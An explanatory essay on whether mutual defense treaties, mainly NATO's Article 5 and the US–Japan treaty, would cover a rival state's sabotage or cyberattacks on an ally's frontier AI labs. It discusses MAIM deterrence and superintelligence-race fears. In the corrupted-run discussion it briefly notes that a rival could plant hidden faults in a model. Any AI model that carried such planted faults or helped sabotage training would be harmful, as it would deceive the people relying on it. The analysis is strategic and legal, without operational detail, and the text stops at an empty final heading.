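# Whether mutual defense treaties cover sabotage or cyberattacks on an ally's AI labs

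## What a defense treaty promises and why a rival might sabotage an AI lab

A mutual defense treaty is an agreement in which states promise to help one another if one of them suffers an armed attack. The best known is the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe. Its signatories were thinking of Soviet armies. Japan has a separate treaty with the United States, and the European Union has its own defense clause. No treaty text settles whether such promises also cover a rival state secretly damaging a private company that trains artificial intelligence (AI).

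### How the promise works

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations requires member states to refrain from the threat or use of force against one another. Article 51 makes an exception for "individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", provided the state reports its actions to the Security Council, the UN body responsible for international peace. The right to self-defense lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. The word "collective" matters for alliances because it allows states that have not been attacked to use force in defense of one that has.

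Article 51 permits that help, and a defense treaty makes it a duty. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty turns the right of self-defense into an obligation to assist. The obligation is looser than its reputation suggests, because each ally takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. During the drafting, the Europeans wanted a guarantee that American troops would come automatically, but the United States declined to give one. The allies have acted under Article 5 only once, after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Their first package of help consisted of measures such as shared intelligence, tighter security at American facilities and permission to fly through allied airspace.

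If the sabotage of a lab amounts to an "armed attack", the host country may respond with force, other states may join in, and its treaty partners owe it some kind of help. If it does not, neither the right to use force under Article 51 nor the treaty's defense clause applies, though friendly governments can still choose to send experts or impose sanctions. NATO's leaders have said that significant cyberattacks and other hybrid attacks (hostile acts such as sabotage, arson and hacking that stay below open war) may qualify as armed attacks, but have not said which ones.

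### What a frontier lab is

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. It needs researchers, engineers, and many thousands of specialized chips, which sit in data centers with their own large power supplies and cooling systems. Its central task is the training run, in which the chips spend weeks or months processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the billions of numbers that make up a model. These numbers, called weights, are the valuable product of the run, and anyone with access to the files that store them can copy them.

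Most of the leading AI labs are American or Chinese. The clearest example in a country allied to the United States is Mistral, in Paris, which unveiled Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. Mistral trained the model from scratch over roughly two months, on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. That comes to nearly six million hours of chip time, a rough measure of what a ruined run would waste. Mistral calls it the best open model built in the West, meaning one whose weights outsiders can download, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) placed it close to the big Chinese models but behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

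Because Mistral publishes its weights, a rival would gain little by stealing them and could hardly destroy them once copies have spread. A rival could still sabotage the next training run or the buildings that house it, and there will be more of both. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets out plans for up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

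If someone sabotaged Mistral or Google DeepMind, it would not be obvious which country had been attacked. Mistral is a private company with owners from several countries. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral announced a €3 billion funding round led by Samsung Electronics of South Korea. The other investors included the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the American chip designer Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet.

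### Why a rival might want to break one

Governments do not normally attack foreign companies for having better technology, but a rival might sabotage an AI lab if it feared that the lab's lead would become impossible to close. If AI systems take over the work of designing better AI systems, a lead of a few months could quickly grow into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A state that alone possessed it might be able to dominate all the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) connects this fear to an idea as old as Thucydides, that states go to war when they fear the balance of power is shifting against them. The paper argues that AI makes the fear worse because AI capabilities cannot be counted the way missiles can. Two governments can look at the same lab and reach very different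 estimates of its progress. The paper also judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so this account of the motive for sabotage is partly a forecast.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, predicts that a great power will threaten to disable a rival's AI project if the rival makes a bid for dominance through AI. Three Americans wrote the paper: Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if every side can carry out such a threat and every side knows it, none will make the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas under MAIM the sabotage comes before the feared project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja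 (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

In *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the threatened acts escalate from covert operations that degrade a training run to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a longer sequence that starts with cyberattacks, then moves to deniable damage to data centers, the killing of researchers, missile strikes, and finally nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before, partly because states already treat cyberattacks as normal, but not missile strikes on civilian companies. The less severe acts have some historical precedent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic work and cyber operations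 against the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs.

The main published objection comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) first made it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that the threat is believable, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear point at which a rival's progress becomes intolerable. Each side would therefore watch the other with near paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence, which Mazarr and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how one government could see another stockpiling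 advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. The essay adds that governments would have to monitor labs in allied Europe, such as Mistral, as well as American ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states will spy on each other's labs and prepare to disrupt them whatever strategists write, so it is better to have steps that all sides understand, talks about limits and means of inspection than to leave each government guessing. They name a line, the point at which AI systems design their successors without human involvement, but deny that deterrence needs an exact one. They note that the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested that threshold.

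The reply is strong on motive but weaker on the hair trigger, because talks and inspections help only if rivals agree to them, and the temptation to sabotage comes earliest between governments that have agreed on nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the further difficulty that if labs become so secure that covert sabotage stops working, only physical strikes are left, and the arrangement becomes more dangerous. Some of the RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an AI industry resilient enough to absorb disruption.

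Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage deters even when nobody can prove who did it. If so, a state has every reason to choose low-level, deniable sabotage, which is also the kind that least fits the term "armed attack" in defense treaties. They also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war, which would make the threat of sabotage a form of self-defense. That is hard to square with Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defense if an armed attack occurs, because training even an alarming model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. But a government caught sabotaging a lab might well claim self-defense anyway.

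Delaney puts the chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. This figure is the product of three personal estimates of the chances that China will fear being overpowered, that it will act on that fear, and that the United States will back down. It therefore shows mainly that one careful reader of the debate considers the scenario plausible.

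### Four cases

For simplicity, Delaney imagines a leading American lab and a Chinese saboteur. A lab in a smaller allied country might look like a safer target, since damaging it does not mean striking a superpower's territory. Defense treaties exist to stop rivals from seeing smaller allies as safer targets. Whether they do so here depends heavily on what the saboteur does, as four invented cases illustrate. In each case, a rival state is behind an attack on the same private company, which trains frontier models in a country that has a defense treaty with the United States. That country is a European member of NATO or, where the Japanese treaty matters, Japan.

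1. The corrupted run. The rival secretly spoils a training run. The company discovers months later that the model is useless and has to start again. It has lost time and a great deal of money, but every machine still works and nobody has come to any harm.
2. The destroyed chips. A cyber operation wrecks the data center's cooling equipment, and the heat ruins a large number of chips. The damage is physical and expensive. Nobody is in danger at any point.
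3. The fire. Agents who conceal their link to the rival state set fire to one of the company's buildings, and several members of staff die.
4. The drone strike. Drones hit the data center in daylight, and the rival state makes no effort to hide that it sent them.

The drone strike has the closest precedent, though it may sound the most far-fetched. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and knocked out banking, payment and delivery services across the region. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. An Iranian news agency said Iran chose the Bahrain site because it suspected the site of supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American armed forces run some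 of their computing on Amazon's commercial cloud, including some intelligence work with Anthropic's model Claude, so it was already hard to separate a company's servers from a military target. However, neither host country belongs to NATO, and Iran struck during an open war, while the hypothetical strike comes in peacetime.

A corrupted training run, by contrast, causes no physical damage, and its worst effect may be doubt about the model. Delaney notes that a rival could plant hidden faults in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and either might be enough to stop a government from trusting it with sensitive tasks.

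The United States has no settled public policy on how to respond to the sabotage of an AI lab, even an American one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, calls the lack of a strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of American AI systems a significant gap, and recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as sanctions. An ally whose lab is sabotaged would have to rely on the general terms of its treaty.

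### The conditions for help

According to NATO, the duty to assist applies when an ally has suffered an armed attack and requests or consents to collective action. For a sabotaged lab, these two conditions can be divided into the six below, and failure to meet any one of them can prevent treaty help.

1. A covered place. The attack has to happen where the treaty applies. NATO's clause covers Europe and North America, with some limits and additions, so a data center in France qualifies and a French company's data center in the Gulf does not.
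2. Grave enough harm. The damage has to be serious enough for an armed attack, a higher bar than mere illegality. The corrupted run is in most trouble here.
3. An attack on the ally itself. Treaties protect states. Someone has to show why harm to a private company, perhaps with foreign owners, is harm to the country where it stands.
4. A responsible state. Article 5 does not strictly require one, since the attackers of 2001 belonged to al-Qaeda, and the allies asked only whether the attack had come from abroad. But before they use force against a government that denies everything, they need good evidence that it was behind the sabotage.
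5. A request. The country that suffered the attack has to ask for help or agree to it, and it may prefer to deal with the matter quietly.
6. A decision by the allies. The North Atlantic Treaty lays down no fixed procedure. In practice the members meet in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, where they decide by consensus whether Article 5 applies, and each government then settles for itself what it will contribute.

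## What NATO has said about cyberattacks and sabotage

The North Atlantic Treaty has 14 articles and does not mention computers or sabotage. The allies have never amended it to add them. Since 2014, they have issued a series of statements about what the existing text can cover. These statements guide how governments read the treaty, but the commitment to mutual defense still rests on the text itself, mainly on three articles.

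### The text of Articles 4, 5 and 6

Article 4 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* is the easiest to use. It commits the allies to consult whenever any one of them believes that something threatens a member's territory, political independence or security. Nobody has to prove an armed attack, so the country that hosts the lab could bring even the corrupted training run to the other allies. Article 4 would only get it a meeting, though, and NATO stresses that such a meeting does not imply that anyone is considering Article 5. A government also doesn't have to hold an Article 4 meeting before it asks for help under Article 5.

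Article 5 applies to "an armed attack against one or more of them in Europe or North America". The treaty does not define "armed attack". According to NATO, an invasion is the obvious example, but the term covers more than open military strikes by a state, and the allies judge each case in good faith. An operation can therefore fall under Article 5 even if it is secret or carried out by hired agents instead of soldiers. The attack must have an international element, since NATO excludes purely domestic terrorism. This is a problem in the first days after the fire, because the allies are looking at a domestic crime until investigators find a link abroad.

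If an armed attack has occurred, the allies treat it as an attack on all of them, and each must help "forthwith" in the way it thinks necessary. The only standard for that choice is that the help must aim to restore and maintain the security of the North Atlantic area. Article 11 loosens the duty further by letting each country act under its own constitution, so a parliament that must approve troop deployments can still block them. An ally that did nothing would break its promise, but one that sent a few forensic specialists and expelled some diplomats could plausibly claim to have kept it. Forensic help might also be more useful than military force to a company trying to find out what happened to its model.

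Sources disagree about who decides whether an armed attack has taken place. *NATO's response to aggression*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, takes the words "they agree that" to mean that all the allies vote on the question. In NATO's own account, the attack and the victim's request are enough to create the duty to help, and the allies may judge the attack together or individually. A declaration by the North Atlantic Council is then a political statement of something already true. The difference would matter if one government blocked consensus over a damaged data center. On NATO's reading, the others could still accept a duty to help and act alone or in smaller groups, but not through a joint NATO operation.

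The second paragraph of Article 5 echoes the UN Charter by requiring the allies to report both the attack and their response to the Security Council. A government that asked for help under Article 5 would therefore find it hard to keep its lab's losses secret. If the saboteur were Russia or China, it would also have a veto in the body receiving the report.

Article 6 covers attacks on the allies' territory in Europe and North America, on Turkey, and on the allies' islands in the North Atlantic area north of the Tropic of Cancer. It also covers attacks on their forces, ships and aircraft in those places and in the Mediterranean. The target has to be inside this area, but the hacker can be anywhere. The location of the machines matters a great deal because AI companies often rent computing power far from home. If a training run were split between France and the Gulf, only the French half would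 be inside the area, and the allies could dispute whether the treaty covered an attack on the run.

### The one invocation

On September 12, 2001, less than 24 hours after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, the Council agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attacks proved to have come from abroad. On October 2, after a briefing on the investigation, the Council decided that the condition was met. Two days later it agreed on eight measures.

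The allies shared intelligence, tightened security and opened their airspace, ports and airfields. They also promised help to countries threatened for supporting the campaign, and offered to replace forces in Europe that the campaign needed elsewhere. Their largest contributions were ships and aircraft. From October 9 until the middle of May 2002, seven NATO radar planes helped patrol American skies, with 830 crew members from 13 countries flying more than 360 sorties. A naval patrol against terrorism in the Mediterranean began on October 26 and continued until 2016. The war in Afghanistan, which the United States and Britain began on October 7, was not a NATO operation. The Council had left the Americans free to act on their own.

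The conditional decision of September 12 is a useful precedent for a sabotaged lab because the allies declared their support before they knew who was responsible. But they still took three weeks to confirm that the attack came from abroad, even though it had happened in public and killed or injured thousands of people. A company with a corrupted model might need months just to rule out a software bug or an engineer's carelessness.

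### How the formula grew from 2014 to 2022

NATO adopted its first cyber defense policy in January 2008, after cyberattacks on public and private institutions in Estonia the year before. In 2010 its leaders recognized that such attacks could threaten the security and stability of whole countries, according to NATO's *Cyber defence* (2023). NATO explicitly linked cyberattacks to collective defense in 2014, at a summit in Wales.

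NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* states that the impact of cyberattacks "could be as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack". It makes cyber defense part of collective defense and leaves the Council to decide "on a case-by-case basis" when an attack would lead to Article 5. Because the declaration compares the harm, an attack that uses code instead of explosives could still count as an armed attack. The declaration does not say how much harm is required. "We don't say exactly which circumstances" would bring a collective response, said Jamie Shea, who ran NATO's division for emerging threats, in ITPro's *NATO adds cyber threats to collective response list*. The article's one example came from American officials, who had said that a cyberattack meant to prepare the way for a military assault would qualify. Peacetime sabotage of a lab would not fit that example, because it would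 not be preparing for an assault.

Under the same paragraph of the declaration, NATO's basic responsibility is to defend its own networks, and each ally is responsible for its national ones. NATO has therefore not undertaken to guard a private AI company, although the company's host country can still ask for help.

At the Warsaw summit in 2016, NATO leaders also addressed hybrid attacks. In a statement quoted by the journalist Ayhan Simsek, they said that the Council could decide to invoke Article 5 in response to hybrid warfare, and that NATO would assist an ally "at any stage of a hybrid campaign". For AI labs this was at least as important as the cyber formula. It lets allies discuss the fire at the company's building as part of a hostile campaign, and it lets the host country seek help before the damage is bad enough for Article 5.

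NATO has changed what it means by "hybrid," according to Colom Piella's *NATO's strategies for responding to hybrid conflicts* (2022). It first used the word for warfare that mixes regular and irregular fighting, and now uses it for the coordinated use of different kinds of power below the threshold of conflict. The label is best read as describing the attacker's method and intention, because the current definition, taken literally, would mean that an attack stops being hybrid once it crosses that threshold. Article 5 depends instead on the result, and a hired arsonist may kill people even if his employer wanted only a scare.

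NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) recognized that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) considered the insertion of "cumulative" the most important change in a fundamental rethinking of how an opponent can cross that threshold. The Christian Science Monitor's *With Russian hackers in mind, NATO takes hard look at cyber strategy* called the move a sea change, made quietly. It is the change that matters most for a patient saboteur, who could previously hope to stay safe by keeping every operation small. The allies can now, in principle, consider those operations together. Four ruined training runs in two years at the same company would look like a campaign, even if any one of them might look like a commercial loss.

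The leaders did not say how many incidents it takes, how close together they must be, or whether one attacker must be behind them all. International lawyers dispute whether states may add up small attacks in this way. The 2021 wording also covers only cyber activities. If the rival corrupted two training runs and then burned down a building, it is unclear whether the fire would count along with the corrupted runs.

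In the communiqué's paragraph on hybrid warfare, the leaders wrote that the Council could invoke Article 5 "as in the case of an armed attack", as if hybrid warfare were a second trigger. Armed attack is the treaty's only trigger, and a summit communiqué cannot amend a treaty that national parliaments have ratified. The leaders corrected this a year later in the Strategic Concept, which sets out NATO's overall strategy. It said that one malicious cyber operation, or a "cumulative set" of them, could be serious enough to count as an armed attack, as quoted by the Russian news agency TASS. The leaders had dropped the qualifications "significant" and "in certain circumstances", which makes this the broadest version of the formula.

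The Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish research institute, noted that the same standard now applied to hybrid operations. It did not consider this a major change, because NATO's *2022 Strategic Concept* (2022) mostly confirmed existing policy and NATO still gave no details of how it would assess a case. The *Strategic Concept* also describes authoritarian rivals as threatening citizens' security through hybrid tactics, "both directly and through proxies", a description that closely fits the fire.

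After explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea in September 2022, the Council warned that any deliberate attack on the allies' critical infrastructure would meet "a united and determined response". The warning did not mention Article 5 or define "critical infrastructure". Each country draws up its own list, so a data center used to train AI models may be on one ally's list but not another's.

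None of the passages that tie cyber or hybrid attacks to Article 5 mentions AI, AI labs or data centers. The closest is a separate paragraph of the 2021 communiqué, in which the leaders adopted a strategy to "foster and protect" emerging and disruptive technologies, a group in which NATO includes AI. They also promised to safeguard sensitive technologies and keep the alliance's technological edge. This gives the allies a stated interest in the safety of a frontier lab, but the paragraph does not link that interest to Article 5. The leaders did single out space in the same communiqué, writing that attacks to, from or within space could lead to the invocation of Article 5.

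### What NATO added in 2026

When NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July 2026, they issued a declaration of six short paragraphs that did not repeat the cyber formula. It mentions hybrid threats once, as part of the general security environment, and cyber assets once, as a complement to other weapons. AI appears only as something NATO uses: the allies are building a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration also contains the slogan "An attack on one is an attack on all", which leaves out the word "armed". Neither omission means much, because leaving a policy out of a declaration does not withdraw it, and a slogan does not change what the treaty covers. The sentence about AI models may matter more over time, because armed forces that depend on a company's models have their own reason to care whether someone has tampered with those models.

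Five days after the summit, on July 13, the Council condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" against critical infrastructure and government bodies. This was more direct than NATO's 2021 statement on the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email servers, in which the Council only acknowledged that several allies had blamed China. As in 2021, however, the Council did not invoke Article 5. It called the Russian operations a threat to allied security and a breach of agreed norms of responsible behavior, but not an armed attack, and it reserved the right to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing".

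In September, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told the German news agency DPA that the alliance would never say exactly what triggers Article 5, but that the Russians clearly understand what it would take. According to iPress.ua's *НАТО не розкриває росії, які дії можуть призвести до застосування статті 5*, a Ukrainian account of the interview, he added that NATO has a range of responses below that threshold, such as Baltic Sentry, an operation to protect undersea cables and pipelines. He said NATO may never make some of these responses public.

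At the end of November, a senior NATO official speaking anonymously to reporters in Brussels confirmed that the alliance's older position still stands. He called it clear and public policy that hybrid attacks, including those in cyberspace, can reach the level at which the allies invoke Article 5. The allies would decide at the time how to respond. BlackSeaNews' *Гібридні атаки РФ можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО* also reports him as saying that Russia has become more willing to risk the lives of people in NATO countries, and pointing to a drone carrying military-grade munitions in Leipzig. He made clear that the allies need not respond in kind and might answer a large cyberattack by imposing sanctions, expelling diplomats or moving troops. Governments can do all of those things without Article 5, which ought to lower expectations of what a lab's host country would receive.

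Officials spent much of the autumn on protecting infrastructure, mainly energy. The Brussels Times' *NATO vows unity against Russia's hybrid threats despite growing sabotages* (2026) describes an October meeting on hybrid threats in Bucharest that focused on the energy sector. A month later, officials and technology companies discussed how digital systems and services underpin collective defense and why they must keep working in a crisis, according to NATO (2026). That description could cover an AI model that an army relies on, but it fits an unfinished training run much less well because nobody depends on the model yet.

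### The argument over a vague threshold

NATO officials have defended the vagueness from the start. At the Wales summit, a senior spokesperson suggested to reporters that ambiguity could itself deter attackers, as IBTimes UK's *Nato Summit 2014* (2014) reported. If NATO announced that only attacks that kill people count, a rival would know that it could wreck a data center's cooling and destroy thousands of chips without triggering Article 5, as long as nobody died. A rival that does not know where the line is has to leave a margin for error, which protects targets that a precise rule would leave exposed.

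Publishing a threshold would also put pressure on the allies to respond to any attack that crossed it, since a weak response would show that their promise was less reliable than they had claimed. A list of protected targets could also become outdated. One drawn up at the 2014 Wales summit would probably have included power grids and banks but almost certainly not AI labs, and that omission would now look deliberate.

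Critics reply that the vagueness conceals how little the allies agree on. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *New NATO Cyber Defense Policy* found the 2014 policy unclear on key issues, including the threshold. The National Interest's *Would NATO Go to War Over a Cyberattack?* complained that NATO had concentrated on adopting a principle and neglected what it would mean in practice. One open question was whether a cyberattack must have physical consequences to qualify. If it must, destroying a lab's chips could qualify, but corrupting a training run would not. All 32 governments can agree to decide case by case while holding opposite views on this question. They would discover their disagreement during a crisis, when a single government can prevent consensus. NATO could answer that a failed public attempt to settle the matter would only show a rival where the alliance is divided, and that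 governments can narrow their differences privately in the crisis exercises they already hold. That answer has some merit, but deterrence depends on what the rival believes, and private agreement does little to change that.

Vagueness also encourages probing, because a rival that does not know where the line is can find out by starting small and doing slightly more each time. It learns from every attack that does not trigger Article 5, and no cyberattack has triggered it since NATO leaders first said in 2014 that one could. If the Russians clearly understand what would trigger Article 5, as Rutte's remarks imply, then uncertainty about it is not deterring them. Read charitably, his remarks mean that the Russians understand how NATO would treat the most serious attacks, such as an open drone strike on a data center, but are unsure about moderately serious ones. They may feel quite safe about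 the corrupted run, which is among the least serious.

The best answer to probing is to respond at every level, so that even a small attack leaves the attacker worse off. The exact position of the threshold then hardly matters. In 2021 the leaders promised to "impose costs" on those who harm the allies, if necessary, and said that the response to a cyberattack need not stay in cyberspace. The official who spoke in November went further and argued that a firm response makes a larger war less likely, because it shows Moscow that its threats don't work. This approach may work against a campaign meant to frighten the public or weaken support for Ukraine, but it is less convincing for AI labs. A government that believes a rival is months away from superintelligence may think that ruining a training run is well worth sanctions and some expelled diplomats.

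The allies could reduce the problem without publishing a threshold. As they did for space, they could name attacks on frontier labs and their data centers as a kind of attack that could lead them to invoke Article 5, and let the Council decide how much harm is required. A rival could then no longer assume that the allies would treat sabotage of a lab as a purely commercial matter. But every target NATO names makes the unnamed ones look a little less protected, including the power stations and chip suppliers the labs depend on.

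## What the US–Japan treaty and other defense pacts cover

NATO's commitments do not cover Japan, so a lab in Tokyo would depend on the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960) between Japan and the United States. Its defense commitment is one sentence in Article V. Each country accepts that an armed attack on either of them "in the territories under the administration of Japan" would also threaten its own security. In that case, each says, it "would act to meet the common danger", following its own "constitutional provisions and processes".

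### What Article V promises

The US–Japan treaty leaves "armed attack" undefined, as NATO's does, but it requires the attack to happen in territory that Japan administers. A data center near Tokyo meets this requirement even if an American company owns it, but servers that a Japanese lab rents in Texas do not.

The US–Japan treaty is one-sided. Japan has to defend the United States only if someone attacks American bases in Japan, according to The National Interest (2024). If a rival sabotaged OpenAI in San Francisco, Japan would have no duty to help, however bad the damage. In return for American protection, Japan lets American forces use bases on its territory under Article VI.

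In notes exchanged the day they signed the treaty, the two governments agreed that the United States must consult Japan before launching combat operations from its bases in Japan, except for operations under Article V. Calling the sabotage of a lab an armed attack would remove that requirement for operations in response.

The amount of help Article V guarantees is debatable. In the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity*, the law professor Erika de Wet argues that no mutual defense pact in the region obliges a partner to send military help, only to consult and consider a response. The words "would act" seem slightly stronger, because a government that only considered a response would not have acted. But it could act by sending investigators or imposing sanctions. The phrase about constitutional processes loosens the duty further by letting each country follow its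 own rules on going to war, and Japan's are unusually strict.

The vagueness was deliberate. The United States had used the same formula in its 1951 treaties with the Philippines and with Australia and New Zealand. In *The Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Allison)*, a letter to a senator, John Allison wrote that American officials had worded these pacts to avoid automatic involvement in a war. He described the first treaty with Japan, also from 1951, as weaker still, because it gave the United States bases without binding it to fight for Japan. Article V therefore gave Japan a stronger commitment than it had before.

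Under Article IV, either country can call for consultations whenever it thinks something threatens Japan's security. Japan could therefore raise incidents short of an armed attack, even the corrupted training run.

### The 2019 statement on cyberattacks

In 2015, a joint U.S.-Japan working group agreed to consult and work together on serious cyber incidents, according to the National Security Archive. The two countries' foreign and defense ministers went further in the *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* on April 19, 2019.

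The US and Japanese ministers affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace and agreed that a cyberattack "could, in certain circumstances, constitute an armed attack" under Article V of the treaty. Their agreement rules out the argument that only conventional weapons count, but it doesn't commit either government to a view of any particular attack. The ministers did not list the circumstances, and Stars and Stripes reported from their press conference that they did not describe how the United States would respond.

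The two governments left the decision to be made "on a case-by-case basis", which was already NATO's formula, and "through close consultations between Japan and the United States". Two governments should reach a decision faster than NATO's 32 members. But a NATO member whose allies disagree can still get help from the willing ones, while Japan has only one treaty partner. If Washington is unconvinced, no other country is obliged to help Japan.

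The sentence ends with the words "as would be the case for any other threat", which show that the ministers meant to judge cyberattacks by the same test as other threats. That test would apply whether a rival destroyed a lab's chips by hacking the cooling system or by burning down the building. The fire and the drone strike could be covered even without the 2019 statement, since nobody doubts that physical violence can be an armed attack if it is serious enough.

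The ministers also made each country responsible for protecting its own networks and critical infrastructure, and put this ahead of joint work. A Japanese lab therefore cannot expect American help with its everyday security.

Japanese officials had pressed for the pledge, according to Japanese media reports cited by Stars and Stripes. Then defense minister Takeshi Iwaya called it "significant from the perspective of deterrence". Japan had reason to feel exposed, since its military cyber defense team had just 150 people, compared with about 6,000 defending the United States, according to Glosserman (2019) in *2+2 Meeting Hits (Almost) All the Right Notes*.

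Michael Bosack, who had helped manage the alliance at the headquarters of American forces in Japan, welcomed the statement in The Japan Times but thought it would mean little without further work. He asked what scale and type of cyberattack would qualify, and how sure the allies would have to be about who was responsible. Both questions are especially hard to answer for a corrupted training run, which is difficult to tell from an accident and which few officials probably had in mind in 2019.

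The statement did not amend the treaty, but it has some legal weight. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty should take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. Both parties joined in the statement, although they agreed on very little in it.

Later statements have done more to widen the alliance's work than to specify the missing circumstances. In January 2023, the ministers announced that attacks to, from or within space could also lead to the use of Article V (U.S.-Japan Security Consultative Committee, *Fact Sheet Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee (“2+2”)*, 2023). In July 2024, they discussed closer cooperation in defensive cyber operations and the security of critical infrastructure (U.S.-Japan Security Consultative Committee, *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee (“2+2”)*, 2024).

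At cyber talks in Washington in the summer of 2026, Japanese and US officials promised to use AI to share information and to exchange assessments of its growing role in cyber threats, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 11th Japan-U.S. Cyber Dialogue* (2026). The document does not mention Article V or armed attack. In late October, the two defense chiefs, Shinjiro Koizumi and Pete Hegseth, moved to strengthen cyber cooperation because attacks were increasing, according to Europa Press' *EEUU y Japón refuerzan la cooperación cibernética* (2026). Neither development withdraws the 2019 position, but a Japanese lab still cannot tell from them which attacks would qualify under Article V.

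### How Japan decides that an attack has occurred

Article V of the US–Japan treaty does not settle whether the United States may act before Japan has declared itself under attack. Japan has consistently said that it must first exercise its own right of self-defense, according to the Lieber Institute. This fits a ruling by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, that a victim must declare that it has suffered an armed attack and ask for help. Tokyo fears that the United States could draw it into a conflict with China or Russia, while Washington worries that a strict reading would prevent it from striking first at, say, a North Korean missile site. Under Japan's position, the United States would have no basis for using Article V in response to sabotage at a lab if Tokyo preferred to treat the sabotage as an ordinary crime.

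Japan defines an armed attack narrowly. Its constitution renounces war, and its governments have long defined an armed attack as an organized and planned use of force against the country from outside. In 2019, the government told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that a cyberattack alone could meet this definition if it did extremely serious harm, comparable to that of a physical attack. The corrupted run would almost certainly not meet it. The ruined chips are physical damage, but a government would struggle to argue that losing one company's hardware did the nation extremely serious harm. The fire killed people, but officials would still have to show that a foreign power organized it.

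The procedure comes from a 2003 law that the Diet revised in 2015. The cabinet draws up a response plan, which includes its finding that an armed attack has occurred and the supporting facts. The Diet then votes on the plan. The prime minister needs the Diet's approval to order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to defend the country, although in an emergency the approval can come afterward. Japan may use force only if no other means will work, and only as much as it needs.

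Until 2014, Japanese governments held that the constitution did not allow them to fight in defense of another country. They now accept that Japan may do so if an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's own survival. To use force in response to an attack on a lab in California, Japan would have to argue that losing the lab threatened its survival.

In May 2025, the Diet passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defense. They let police and the Self-Defense Forces enter and disable computers that attackers are using, including computers abroad. Glosserman had warned in 2019 that Japanese defenders might be breaking the law if they entered an enemy's systems in anticipation of an attack. Under the new laws, an independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance. The government may also analyze certain data from internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders,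 and operators of essential infrastructure must report intrusions. The laws take effect in stages through 2027.

Japan's active cyber defense laws do not change the definition of an armed attack. The government treats operations under these laws as an extension of policing, so Japan can act against a hacker without declaring itself under attack. That could make Japan less likely to turn to Article V of the US–Japan treaty, since it can now try these operations first.

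The laws would only partly help an AI lab. Police can step in when an attack threatens serious harm to life or property, which could include an attack on a data center full of expensive chips. The Self-Defense Forces have a narrower role, mainly protecting the computers of public bodies, essential infrastructure and defense suppliers. When the laws passed, essential infrastructure meant 15 sectors, including electricity and finance but not AI development. The new powers are also meant to stop attacks that are imminent or under way. If a company discovers after several months that someone has ruined its model, disabling the attacker's server may protect future training runs but will not restore the model.

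### Other defense pacts

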